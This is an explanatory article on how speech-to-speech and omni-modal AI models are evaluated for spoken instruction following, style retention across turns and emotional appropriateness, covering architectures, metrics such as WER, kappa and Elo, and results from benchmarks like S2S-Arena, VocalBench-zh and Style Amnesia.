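# Evaluating speech-to-speech and omni-modal models on spoken instruction following and emotional appropriateness

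## What a speech-to-speech model does and what can go wrong in its answer

A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and replies in speech. People use these models as phone agents, language tutors and general assistants. In July 2026, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Evaluating a speech-to-speech model means asking whether its answer does what the speaker wanted and whether it suits the state the speaker is in. Both questions are harder than for a text chatbot because the answer has a voice as well as words.

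A speech-to-speech model's answer can fail in its tone or its content. Suppose a woman says, her voice shaking, that her dog died this morning and she needs to cancel his vet appointment. The model replies that it is sorry to hear about her dog, and that she can cancel by phone or on the clinic's website. The words are fine, but the voice is as quick and bright as a radio advertisement, and she hangs up. In another case, a man who has missed his train and is close to tears asks when the next one leaves. In a low, unhurried voice that suits his distress, the model tells him not to worry and that the next train leaves at ten past six, when it actually leaves at ten to six.

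A grader who reads only the transcripts will pass the first reply and fail the second, while one who judges only how the replies are spoken will do the reverse.

### Two architectures

The older way to build such a system is the cascade, which chains three models together. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a text language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this, and OpenAI now says that its responses were slow and stilted and that information could be lost between models.

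The shake in the woman's voice is lost at the recogniser, because a plain transcript has no place for it. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on a newer speech model, notes that only text passes between the parts of a cascade, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. The synthesiser then has to choose the reply's pitch, pace and warmth from the text alone. In the case of the dog, the words themselves carry the bad news, so a good synthesiser might well arrive at a soft voice. If she had said only that she needed to cancel Max's appointment, the text would have offered no clue. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the recogniser writes "five" for "nine", every later step works from "five". *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) lists this propagation of errors, together with delay and the loss of vocal cues, among the known weaknesses of the design.

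Developers can add a part to a cascade that labels the speaker's emotion and passes the label on. *S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems in which separate modules handled the words and the vocal traits. But a label such as "sad" captures little of what a voice conveys. A cascade does have an advantage for evaluators, because every step leaves text behind. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026), a product announcement from the voice company ElevenLabs, points out that this text lets a developer tell a misheard word from a wrong decision. ElevenLabs sells the cascade it announces there as a "Speech to Speech" model because audio goes in and audio comes out. This is a vendor's usage, but it is sensible because the term describes what a system does and leaves open how it is built.

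An end-to-end model does the same job without first reducing the user's speech to a transcript. Jiang and colleagues find that current models have three main components. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, either continuous vectors or discrete tokens (units from a fixed inventory, which a language model can process much as it processes pieces of words). A language model uses these to work out the reply, and a decoder turns the reply into sound. So the shake in the voice can, in principle, reach the language model.

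A model may receive acoustic information but make little use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) erased acoustic information from two models that accept speech and answer in text, and measured how far their scores fell. On MELD, a collection of emotional dialogue, the drop was 18.0% for Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model, and 3.1% for Ultravox. The paper interprets this as a sign that both models had the information but left most of it unused. An end-to-end model can therefore behave much like a cascade. *AzeroS* (2026) found that cascades still outperformed most end-to-end models on VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants, but trailed them on AIR-Bench, where tone of voice helps.

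ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was end-to-end, processing audio within a single model, but it waited for a silence before it answered. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can take in and produce speech at the same time. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that OpenAI opened the next version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a second, stronger model in the background and speaks the result, so even in an end-to-end system the content of a reply may come from one model and its voice from another.

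### Omni-modal models and the text inside them

An omni-modal model takes several kinds of input, typically text, audio, images and video, and can produce speech as well as text. So the right tone for an answer may depend on an image as much as on the user's voice.

Many of these models write their answer before or while they speak it. In the common design, a component called the Thinker produces text and another called the Talker produces speech. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Thinker that takes in all the input and generates the reply as text. The Talker receives that text as the Thinker produces it, along with the earlier conversation and some of the Thinker's internal representations, and generates sound from them. This context allows it to vary loudness, intonation and emotion. *XBot-Omni* (2026), which describes a model for robots, follows the same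 speech design. Other models alternate pieces of text and speech in one stream. The eight models that *OmniACBench* (2026) tested include both kinds.

One reason to go through text is that most of the reasoning ability is in text language models. *TASTE2* identifies the central open question as whether a model that handles speech and text jointly keeps the competence of the underlying text model. *Speech-Omni-Lite* (2026) argues that splitting the work also lets developers tune each half for its own task. The delay is small because the Talker can start on the first words while the Thinker is still generating the rest.

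The drawback is that each reply now exists as both text and speech, and the two can differ. Text units and speech units come at different rates, and the Qwen report attributes skipped words, mispronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers to this mismatch. The report's new alignment method reduces these errors. If the Thinker writes "do not take it with milk" and the Talker drops the "not", the text is correct but the user hears the opposite instruction.

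The voice can differ from the text in the same way. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a model for empathetic voice agents, the Thinker puts an instruction about manner before the words it applies to, and can add markers for vocal events at exact points. Finding the instruction "gently" in the text does not show that the voice was gentle. The transcript on a user's screen is no more reliable. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the wording, timing and assigned speaker of the newest message in ChatGPT's voice display can change as more speech arrives.

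### Content, delivery and two kinds of error

The content of a spoken reply is the words a transcript would show. Its delivery is the voice's pitch, pace, loudness, emphasis, pauses and emotional colour. Paralinguistic information is broader and covers whatever the user's or the model's voice conveys beyond the words. Jiang and colleagues include the speaker's age and social background, as well as emotion and speaking style.

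A content error is a fault that shows up in a transcript of the spoken reply. A tone error is a fault in the emotion or attitude of the voice, which the transcript doesn't show. "Ten past six" was a content error, and the radio-advertisement voice was a tone error. The dropped "not" is also a content error, even if the Thinker's text was correct, because the transcript is made from the audio.

Some faults of delivery are not tone errors. In an example from *S2S-Arena*, the user speaks a sentence at one and a half times normal speed and asks the model to say it first at that speed and then very slowly. If the model says the sentence only once, it makes a content error, which shows in the transcript. But if it says the sentence twice, the first time at normal speed, the transcript is perfect and the emotion and attitude are fine, even though the model hasn't done what the user asked.

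A harder case is a user who says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice and gets the cheerful answer "Great, glad to hear it!" The words are wrong for this speaker, and saying them in a different tone would not fix them. The reply therefore has a content error and probably a tone error too. An evaluator who has only the two transcripts will miss both, so anyone who checks a reply's content by reading it as text also needs to know how the user sounded.

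### The measuring tools

Word error rate compares a transcript with a reference text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "please call my mother at nine" and the transcript has "please call mother at five", there is one missing word and one substitution in six words, a rate of 33%. The two errors count equally, although dropping "my" is harmless and "five" gives the wrong time for the call. Evaluators use the measure to score a recogniser's transcript of the user's speech and to check whether a model's audio matches the text it wrote. For the second use, the audio has to be transcribed first, and mistakes in that transcription affect the score. The measure ignores tone of voice, so a furious reading and a gentle one can both have an error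 rate of zero.

Evaluators use judges for qualities that can't be counted in this way. Pointwise judging scores one reply alone, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations with several turns, uses both. Its pointwise judges check each reply against a rubric, a written list of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the percentage the reply meets, so six out of eight gives 75. Its pairwise judges compare two anonymous replies. The two methods can disagree. Human raters put GPT-4o Realtime above Step-Audio-Chat (both now old systems) on the rubrics, by 77.38 to 71.86, but below it in the pairwise ratings, by 1030 to 1049. Pairwise judging also can't show whether either reply is good, since one wins even if both answers to the woman with the dog are chirpy.

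Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages, and r runs from −1 to 1. Suppose listeners give four replies the marks 1, 2, 4 and 5, and an automatic judge gives the same replies 3, 3, 4 and 4. The correlation is 0.95, even though the judge gave a 3 to the reply that listeners marked 1. Correlation is unaffected by differences in level and spread, so a high r does not mean that the judge's marks can be read as if listeners had given them.

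When the judgements are categories, such as pass and fail, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues compared human choices with those of Gemini 2.5-Pro as an audio-model judge (a language model that accepts audio and scores or compares replies). The two agreed in 82.87% of cases. With two possible outcomes, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about 0.66 (the published value is 0.6553). If two raters each passed 90% of all replies, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and the same 82.87% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.05.

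Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many pairwise results into one number per model. From the current ratings of models A and B one first computes the score that A should expect, and then corrects A's rating by the difference between that and the result:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} \qquad R'_A = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change after each match. Two new models, both rated 1000, each have an expected score of 0.5. *S2S-Arena* sets K at 32, so the winner of their first match moves to 1016, while *MTalk-Bench* sets K at 4, so the winner moves to 1002. A 50-point gap in one table is therefore not comparable with a 50-point gap in the other. A rating also depends on which opponents a model met and in what order. Qwen 2.5-Omni came first in *S2S-Arena* with 1246.1, though it lost most of its matches against each of the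 two models just below it.

### From PARADISE to present benchmarks

Several of these tools were in use long before the models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a single performance score for spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetables. One common method until then was to compare a system's answers with a key, which tied the score to one way of conducting the dialogue. PARADISE measures task success as the kappa between the facts that caller and system exchanged and the facts that the caller's task required. From this it subtracts costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding:

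$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \, \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i \, \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function N puts success κ and each cost c on a common scale, and the weights α and w come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented data, in which success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. The system that conveyed more facts correctly scores −0.44 and the one that needed fewer repairs scores 0.44, though the difference is not statistically significant. The formula has no term for how the system's voice sounds, which could affect the result only through the satisfaction ratings. Evaluation still relied mostly on text after language models arrived. Of eleven earlier benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues compare, nine judge outputs as text, one judges speech and one varies by task. In *MTalk-Bench* and *S2S-Arena*, human and machine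 judges evaluate the audio itself. In the Speech Agent Arena, which Kim cites in October 2026, people hold blind live conversations with two models and choose between them.

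## Spoken instruction following: doing what is asked and speaking as asked

Researchers use "instruction following" for three different abilities of a speech-to-speech model. The first is carrying out a spoken request, such as giving three tips on learning the guitar, where any intelligible voice will do. The second is following an instruction about how to speak, such as "say it slowly, then fast", where the delivery must also be right. The third is responding to an unstated cue. For example, if a caller who asks how to plan a rainy day sounds about six years old, a good answer suits a child of that age.

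Each ability needs different evidence. An evaluator can check the guitar tips in a transcript, but needs a recording of the reply to know whether it was spoken slowly and then quickly. In the child's case, the evaluator needs a recording of the question too, and has to decide what a good answer would be, because the user never specified one.

Some requests are hard to classify. "Repeat this at twice my speed" is an explicit instruction, but a model can follow it only if it detects how fast the user spoke. "Explain it as if I were six" looks like an instruction about manner, but a transcript is mostly enough to judge the response.

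### Four levels

Jiang and colleagues sort their benchmark items into four levels, according to whether the voice matters in the question, in the answer, in both or in neither. At level 1, only the words count. The user asks what could be causing a headache, and a correct reply gives medically plausible causes in any voice. At level 2, the model has to use something in the user's voice but can reply neutrally, as in the paper's example of the child and the rainy day. At level 3, a user speaking in an ordinary voice asks for a tongue twister at fast, medium and slow speeds, and the model has to vary its own voice. At level 4, a user says cheerfully, "Tell him in Chinese that Mike will arrive tomorrow", and the Chinese sentence should sound cheerful too.

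Level 1 tests spoken requests, level 2 unstated cues and level 3 voice instructions. Level 4 is harder to place because it includes both unstated cues and explicit instructions. The message about Mike contains an unstated cue, since nobody asked for a cheerful translation. The earlier example of a user who speaks at one and a half times normal speed also depends on both voices, but that user explicitly asks to hear the sentence back at the same speed. A poor result at level 4 can therefore mean that a model misses unstated cues or that it fails to follow explicit instructions.

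### From 293 seeds to 1,243 items

Jiang and colleagues asked 19 researchers to propose five tasks for each of four domains: education, social interaction, entertainment and medical consultation. They picked 19 tasks from the proposals, including sarcasm detection, emphasis control and singing, and wrote at least ten scripts for each. A speech synthesiser read the neutral scripts. For strong emotions or distinctive speakers, the team recorded people or took clips from existing collections of emotional speech. They added background noise, such as street or café sounds. Four native Mandarin speakers then removed recordings with audible faults, unclear expression or a mismatch in meaning, which left 293 seed items.

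GPT-4o wrote the scripts for the other 950 items, 50 for each task. It wrote each script using five randomly chosen seeds as examples, and a controllable speech synthesiser turned the script into audio. The team did not filter these items, but they checked 100 of them, 25 from each level, and found 90% agreement on the level and 93% on the vocal trait. If the 90% rate holds for all 950, about 95 are at the wrong level.

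The finished benchmark has 81 items at level 1, 329 at level 2, 475 at level 3 and 358 at level 4. Level 1 is narrow, since 24 of its 32 seeds only test whether a model answers in the language of the question.

### Ten systems compared

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ten systems released between 2023 and 2025 and ran 1,001 pairwise comparisons on the generated items, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They favoured pairs with a moderate gap in rating, because a match between near-equals or between very unequal systems adds little information. Each system starts at 1000. These are the Elo ratings by level:

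| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-realtime | 1064.4 | 1199.2 | 1241.7 | 1071.3 |
| Doubao | 1029.5 | 1163.7 | 1148.2 | 1205.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni | 1072.2 | 1109.1 | 1136.2 | 1123.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1053.1 | 1086.3 | 1082.6 | 1093.8 |
| FunAudioLLM | 957.5 | 1013.1 | 1056.0 | 1087.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 980.6 | 949.7 | 1130.1 | 1050.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 977.7 | 965.2 | 920.2 | 942.4 |
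| Mini-Omni | 985.8 | 803.0 | 769.8 | 835.7 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 955.3 | 831.3 | 793.7 | 796.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 923.9 | 879.4 | 721.5 | 794.0 |

The top six models come from companies and the bottom four from universities. GPT-4o-realtime leads clearly at level 3, where the user asks for a particular delivery, but falls behind Doubao, Qwen 2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice at level 4. This may mean that it followed instructions about delivery better than it picked up on cues.

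The paper concludes that the gap between industrial and academic systems widens as tasks get harder. LLaMA-Omni is rated about the same as Kimi-Audio at level 1, but more than 300 points below GPT-4o-realtime at level 3. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratings at level 1 may be close together simply because there were too few matches to separate them. The generated set has 49 items at level 1, 248 at level 2, 395 at level 3 and 258 at level 4. The highest and lowest ratings are 148, 396, 520 and 412 points apart, respectively, so the levels with more items have a wider spread. The paper doesn't give the number of comparisons per level. If they were proportional to the number of items, each system had only about ten matches at level 1, and a match can move a rating by at most 32 points.

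The paper's architectural explanations are also poorly supported. It credits a type of speech decoder with better expression at level 4, citing Doubao's lead over LLaMA-Omni as evidence, but the design of Doubao's decoder is not public.

### Agreement with human listeners

Before using Gemini as the judge, Jiang and colleagues compared its judgments with people's. Nineteen Mandarin-speaking researchers judged 432 pairs of replies to the seed items, and Gemini chose the same winner in 358 of them, the 82.87% agreement mentioned earlier. Chance alone would produce about 216 matches. Gemini had 142 more than that, which is 66% of the 216 additional matches possible and gives a kappa of 0.66. Qwen2.5-Omni, the other candidate judge, agreed with people on 73.15% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.4667.

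Two people independently judged a tenth of the 432 pairs and agreed on 83.7%, so Gemini seems to agree with a person about as well as another person does. But that tenth is only about 43 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way. The pilot also included very unequal systems, with human ratings from 714 to 1365, and these matches are presumably easier to judge than a match between GPT-4o-realtime and Doubao.

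The two rankings also differ in places. People ranked LLaMA-Omni last of six systems, behind SpeechGPT and Mini-Omni, but in the main experiment it scored more than 200 points above both. Gemini's judgments may not be the cause, since the items were different and the pilot was small, but the order of the weaker systems is not settled. People also ranked a cascade of Whisper (a speech recogniser), GPT-4o and a synthesiser second, with 1207 points, although a plain transcript would have removed the tone from every question.

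### One verdict on three criteria

Gemini's prompt lists three criteria for judging a reply: whether it carries out the instruction, whether it recognises or responds to the vocal cues in the question, and whether it sounds fluent, complete and natural. Gemini must then answer only which of the two replies wins, with no ties allowed.

Suppose one reply gives the tongue twister at three clearly different speeds but garbles a word, and the other is flawless but keeps one speed throughout. If the first reply wins, the judge might have valued the change of speed, missed the garbled word, or preferred the voice. The verdict doesn't show which, and neither does the total of a thousand verdicts. One reply also wins even when both ignore the instruction.

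The paper's case studies show that a developer who saw only the ratings would not know whether to work on a model's knowledge or its voice. Kimi-Audio beat SpeechGPT in 76% of their matches, and Jiang and colleagues connect some of its losses to a voice that often sounds weak or feeble. Doubao won 71% of its matches against GPT-4o-realtime. The researchers find that GPT-4o-realtime has more knowledge, but suggest that Doubao's more colloquial and expressive manner helped it win some of those matches.

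The levels don't solve the problem, because the printed prompt has no separate version for each level. By definition, the voice doesn't count at level 1, but the judge's instructions still mention expressiveness and sound quality, so a response to a question about headaches can win because its voice is pleasant.

### Counting voice instructions separately

The alternative is to mark each reply pass or fail on its own and report the types of instruction separately. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 systems in English on 12 abilities. Its instruction-following set has 900 items of 16 types. Most types concern content, style, situation or format, and one group concerns the voice. Kimi-Audio did best among the end-to-end models, following 48.59% of the instructions. A cascade built on GPT-4o followed 66.33%, although Liu and colleagues observe that it could not control paralinguistic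 features. A system can therefore lead on instruction following without being able to change its voice on request.

*VocalBench-zh* (2025), the Mandarin counterpart, shows this in more detail. It tests 14 models and a cascade on 1,000 instructions, of which 200 concern the voice. Fifty of these only require the model to repeat a sentence, while the others also specify an emotion, a speed, or both. In one, a user who has inherited a large sum from a relative they barely knew wants the model to repeat their question in a surprised tone without answering it. In another, the model must repeat a sentence about a falling ginkgo leaf at twice the user's speed. In a third, it must repeat a complaint about a friend who called the user selfish, in an angry tone and at half the user's speed.

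An emotion classifier checks the tone and the length of the recording checks the speed. A reply that breaks any part of the instruction fails. Here are the passes out of 50 for five of the systems, with their rate on all 1,000 instructions:

| System | Repeat | Emotion | Speed | Speed and emotion | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 47 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 73.3% |
| Cascade (Qwen3-8B) | 38 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 60.8% |
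| Kimi-Audio | 41 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 50.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 33 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 33.6% |

Qwen2.5-Omni followed 12 of the 50 emotion instructions, and no system did better. On the 150 items that require a change of voice, Kimi-Audio had the best total, with 23 followed (15%). Qwen3-Omni had by far the highest overall rate, but followed only 16 of the 150. These items make up 15% of the set, so a model that failed all of them could still score 85%.

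Even the count of 12 passes may be too high. *VocalBench-zh* describes Qwen2.5-Omni's voice as almost entirely neutral in tone. If so, the classifier probably detected emotion in some recordings where a listener would hear none. The cascade also passed 12 emotion items, although its authors describe cascaded speech as flat. A strict speed test has the opposite weakness, since a model that speaks audibly faster but not twice as fast may get no credit.

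The same benchmark has a separate set for unstated cues. Its queries are in an angry, happy, sad, surprised or neutral voice, and the user gives no instruction about tone. A language model scores the words of each reply from 1 to 5. For the voice, the score is

$$a = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

where p is the classifier's probability that the reply expresses emotion i, and r is a rating of how well that emotion suits the query. If a reply to a sad user is 60% likely to be neutral and 40% likely to be sad, and the ratings for those emotions are 3 and 5, the voice scores 3.8. A reply passes if its words and its voice each score at least 3.

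Qwen3-Omni's words passed in 98.8% of cases, but its voice passed in only 40.6%. GLM-4-Voice had the best voice result, at 59.6%. VocalNet2-8B scored higher for words than the smaller VocalNet2-1.7B (4.456 compared with 3.918), but the share of suitable voices was nearly the same (43.6% and 43.2%). A larger language model seems to improve what a system says to an upset user, but not how it sounds.

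*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that speech abilities lagged. It has a basic and an advanced track of 20 test sets each, covering understanding, reasoning and oral conversation. Open-source models did rather well on everyday questions, but they followed instructions less well than the text models they were built on and did poorly on the advanced tests of paralinguistic information. The English sets that test voice instructions are small. *From Text to Talk* (2025) lists 54 items that ask for a specified tone and 44 for a specified style.

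*CoSTA* (2026), a paper on faster speech models, still uses *URO-Bench* and describes how it grades content. A recogniser transcribes the reply and GPT-4o mini scores the transcript. UTMOS then predicts how listeners would rate the clarity, naturalness and fluency of the speech. A model asked for a sad voice can do well on both measures with a clear, natural and cheerful one, so items about tone need another measure. Liu and colleagues also criticise *URO-Bench* because the synthesiser left numerical expressions out of the spoken questions, so models can't follow instructions that depend on them.

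### Keeping a style for several turns

All these tests score a single reply. But someone who asks an assistant to speak slowly, perhaps because they are hard of hearing, wants the next reply to be slow as well. Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) tested whether models keep a requested style in later replies in *Style Amnesia*.

Each conversation began with an instruction telling the model to speak in one of ten styles throughout. The styles were sad, happy, angry or neutral; loud or quiet; fast or slow; and a North American or an Indian accent. Every style used the same 100 opening topics, so each model had 1,000 conversations of four replies. A simulated user, built from a speech recogniser, GPT-5 mini and a speech synthesiser, kept the conversation going.

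Loudness and pace have no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues compared each reply with the same model's reading of the same text at a normal volume. A "loud" reply passes if it measures louder than that reading. For pace, they compared the two recordings' words per minute in the same way. A model that ignores the instruction should pass about half the time, and one that speaks only slightly more slowly than usual can score 100% for "slow". An emotion classifier picked the most likely of the four emotions, and another classifier judged the accent.

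The first-turn rate is the percentage of first replies in the requested style. The degradation rate is the average fall from that figure over the later replies:

$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K} \max(IF_1 - IF_j,\, 0)$$

IF is the rate at turn j, and K is the number of replies, here 4. GPT-4o mini sounded sad in 85% of first replies, 32% of second replies, 18% of third replies and 9% of fourth replies. The falls from the first reply are 53, 67 and 76 points, so D, their average, is 65.3. Turns on which a model improves count as zero, so they can't cancel the losses.

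The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, before GPT-Live and Qwen3.5-Omni. Each cell gives the first-turn rate followed by the degradation rate:

| System | Sad | Loud | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 72 / 21.3 | 57 / 0.7 | 99 / 9.7 | 99 / 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 26.7 | 67 / 6.3 | 89 / 3.3 | 100 / 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 / 65.3 | 77 / 9.3 | 87 / 4.0 | 99 / 20.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17 / 14.0 | 46 / 0.7 | 89 / 27.0 | 81 / 27.0 |
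| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17 / 14.3 | 38 / 1.3 | 47 / 14.3 | 40 / 0.0 |
| Cascade, reminded each turn | 62 / 2.0 | 96 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.7 | 100 / 0.7 |

Degradation has to be read alongside the first-reply score. Qwen2.5-Omni shows no degradation on "slow" because it did worse than chance from the start. Step-Audio 2 mini lost only 1 point on anger because it expressed anger in only 1% of first replies.

A high first-turn rate can also be misleading when a model already speaks in the requested style by default. Step-Audio 2 mini sounded happy in 100% of first replies when asked to, but 93.7% of its replies also sounded happy in conversations where the instruction concerned only speed or volume. The 100% is therefore little evidence that it followed an instruction. The same caution applies to the North American accent, which all five models used most of the time anyway.

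The figures for emotion are less certain than those for pace and loudness. Lin and colleagues had three people judge each of 720 clips, and the emotion classifier's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.476, compared with 0.809 for the accent classifier. People also often disagree with each other about emotion in speech, and the paper cites agreement of 0.27 and 0.43 in two well-known collections. This much classifier error can shift all the scores up or down, but it is unlikely to have caused a fall from 85% to 9%.

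The cascade in the last row pairs GPT-5 mini with Google's Gemini speech synthesiser, which receives the style instruction again at every turn. Lin and colleagues treat the cascade as an upper bound, but three of the models beat it on the first reply for sadness. Its results show that a system can keep a style when the instruction is repeated.

### Why the style fades, and what helps

A model might lose the style because it no longer has access to the instruction or because it has access but doesn't act on it. To test this, Lin and colleagues asked models to restate the instruction before each later reply. The three commercial models did so correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o mini restated the request for sadness every time, in the same test where its rate of sad replies fell to 9% without the reminder. Step-Audio 2 mini restated its instructions correctly only 55% to 89% of the time.

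Restating the instruction also helped. For GPT-4o mini, it cut the degradation rate from 65.3 to 30.3 for sadness, from 49.7 to 14.9 for the Indian accent and from 20.9 to 1.5 for slow speech. GPT-4o's rate for sadness fell from 26.7 to 14.9. Gemini Live's rate fell less, from 21.3 to 17.3, and Step-Audio 2 mini's barely changed. This method requires an extra exchange before every reply, which few people would tolerate in a real conversation, though a developer might be able to hide it.

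Another possible remedy, putting the instruction in the system message, where a developer sets a model's behaviour for a whole conversation, made things worse. When told to sound sad, GPT-4o did so in 39% of first replies if the instruction was in the system message and in 78% if the user gave it. For slow speech, the figures were 56%, which is close to chance, and 100%. GPT-4o mini produced an Indian accent in 89% of first replies when the user asked for it and in none when the instruction was in the system message. A company that set its phone agent's voice in the system message would have had trouble with these models from the first reply, before any fading began.

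Lin and colleagues looked for a cause of the fading in Step-Audio 2 mini, whose weights are public. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier piece of the conversation as it generates the next. The share of attention on the speed instruction fell from about 8% in the first reply to under 0.6% in the fourth. That fits the fading, but some of the decline is expected because the same total attention covers more text as a conversation gets longer. Step-Audio 2 mini was also the only model that often failed to restate the instruction, so this result may not explain the fading in the others.

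Lin and colleagues classified transcripts of the replies to "speak angrily" and "speak sadly" and found that the emotion in the words weakened over the turns, as it did in the voice. Some models also followed instructions about pace partly through their choice of words. When asked to speak fast, Gemini Live used fewer words, whereas GPT-4o said as many or more in less time.

Users can also add to an instruction or change it. In a further test, the user asked for an Indian accent in the first turn and slow speech in the second. GPT-4o did both in 88% of second replies and 59.3% of fourth replies, while Gemini Live stayed at 97% or above. When the requests were for fast and angry speech, each model did both in only about 2% of fourth replies. Replacing one style with another was easier at first. When the user switched from anger to sadness, GPT-4o dropped the anger at once and sounded sad in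 82% of its next replies, but in only 40% two turns later.

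## Emotional appropriateness: what counts as a fitting reply

A reply is emotionally appropriate if its words and voice suit the speaker's emotional state and situation. Suppose a man whose wife has just died phones his bank and asks, in a flat, exhausted voice, how many copies of the death certificate it needs. The reply "I'm sorry for your loss. We need one copy, and we'll post it back to you" is appropriate if the voice is quiet and unhurried. It would be inappropriate in a sales voice, or if two minutes of condolences came before the answer.

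Appropriateness is easy to confuse with other things that researchers test. A model that correctly recognises that a user is sad still has to decide whether to console them or just answer. When a user asks for an emotion, as in "say this sadly", the model doesn't have to judge which emotion fits. Mirroring means replying in the user's own emotion, which suits a happy user better than an enraged one. Naturalness concerns only whether a voice sounds human.

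Researchers score emotional appropriateness in different ways. *EmoOmni* (2026), which covers models that also see the user on video, gives the emotion in a spoken reply 0 points if it conflicts with the user's, 1 if it is polite but flat or formulaic, and 2 if the approach is right and the intensity matches. *EchoChat* (2026) has a judge score words and voice separately from 1 to 5, so that a high score on one cannot offset a low score on the other. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) scores support for the user's need, wording, understanding of the emotion, and emotional support, but GPT-4 assigns these scores to written replies with emotion labels, before any speech is synthesised. *Sympatheia* (2026) has people rate appropriateness from 1 to 5 and separately measures how much a model's replies vary with the target emotion, which can be high even if every reply is inappropriate.

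### Hard cases

An angry user may need a calm reply, and the words matter as well as the voice. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which an angry adult says, "How many times have I told you? Why won't you listen!" Doubao answered, "Calm down buddy, what's wrong?" Gemini Audio apologised, asked the user to explain again and said it was ready to listen. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave Doubao 1 out of 3 and Gemini Audio 3, because telling angry people to calm down tends to make them angrier. The fault is mostly in Doubao's words, so a softer voice would not have helped much.

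It is hard to judge how much sympathy to offer the widower. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in chatbots, participants complained of getting advice when they had asked only for facts. One remarked that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another had expected empathy to mean phrases like "I am so sorry", but came to want something subtler, such as an answer whose form suited the situation. On *EmoOmni*'s scale, the bank's brief answer might get only 1 point for being safe but flat, even if it is what the widower wants.

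Sarcasm reverses the meaning of the words, so what the model should say depends on the user's tone of voice. In another case from *SpeechParaling-Bench*, a user says sarcastically, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" Gemini Audio treated this as praise and replied that it was glad the user thought it was good. A model could also make the opposite mistake and apologize to a user who meant the praise.

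Some users want no warmth. In a third case, a user says in a cold voice that they paid no attention to lunch and just ate something. Gemini Audio scored 3 for replying that this was no problem and that sometimes we just need to eat. Qwen3-Omni-Realtime scored 2 for chatting about whether the food had been bland or spicy, since the user had already dropped the subject. These scores seem right, but the judge's explanation refers to the prosody "implied by the text", so the judge may have inferred the reply's tone from its words.

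### Four rival standards

People can disagree about whether a reply is fitting because they apply different standards. For example, a woman might shout at an airline's voice agent that the airline has cancelled her flight twice and she will miss her sister's wedding.

One view is that a reply should match the user's emotion. Matching shows that the listener understands how much the matter means to the speaker, and someone sharing happy news is disappointed by a flat voice. By this standard, a serene answer to the woman is an error because it sounds indifferent. Matching the strength of an emotion is easier to defend than matching the emotion itself. *EmoOmni*'s top mark, for instance, requires enough comfort for an agitated user, which is not the same as sounding agitated. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), an analysis of conversations with companion chatbots, found that the more strongly users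 expressed any of the emotions it measured, the more strongly the chatbots expressed it too. This is much less welcome when the user is in despair than when the user is happy.

Another view is that a good reply helps the user regulate their emotion. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the psychologist James Gross's model of emotion regulation, in which a person identifies an emotional state, selects a strategy and carries it out. It classifies the user's emotion by whether it is pleasant and how intense it is, and assigns a strategy to each combination. Anger and fear call for de-escalation, sadness for acknowledgement that doesn't play it down, and excitement for shared joy. Joining in the woman's outrage would therefore be an error. The best argument for this view is that it takes into account what a reply does for the user and not just how it sounds. Its weakness is that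 it treats her anger as the problem, when the anger is justified and she needs a seat on another plane.

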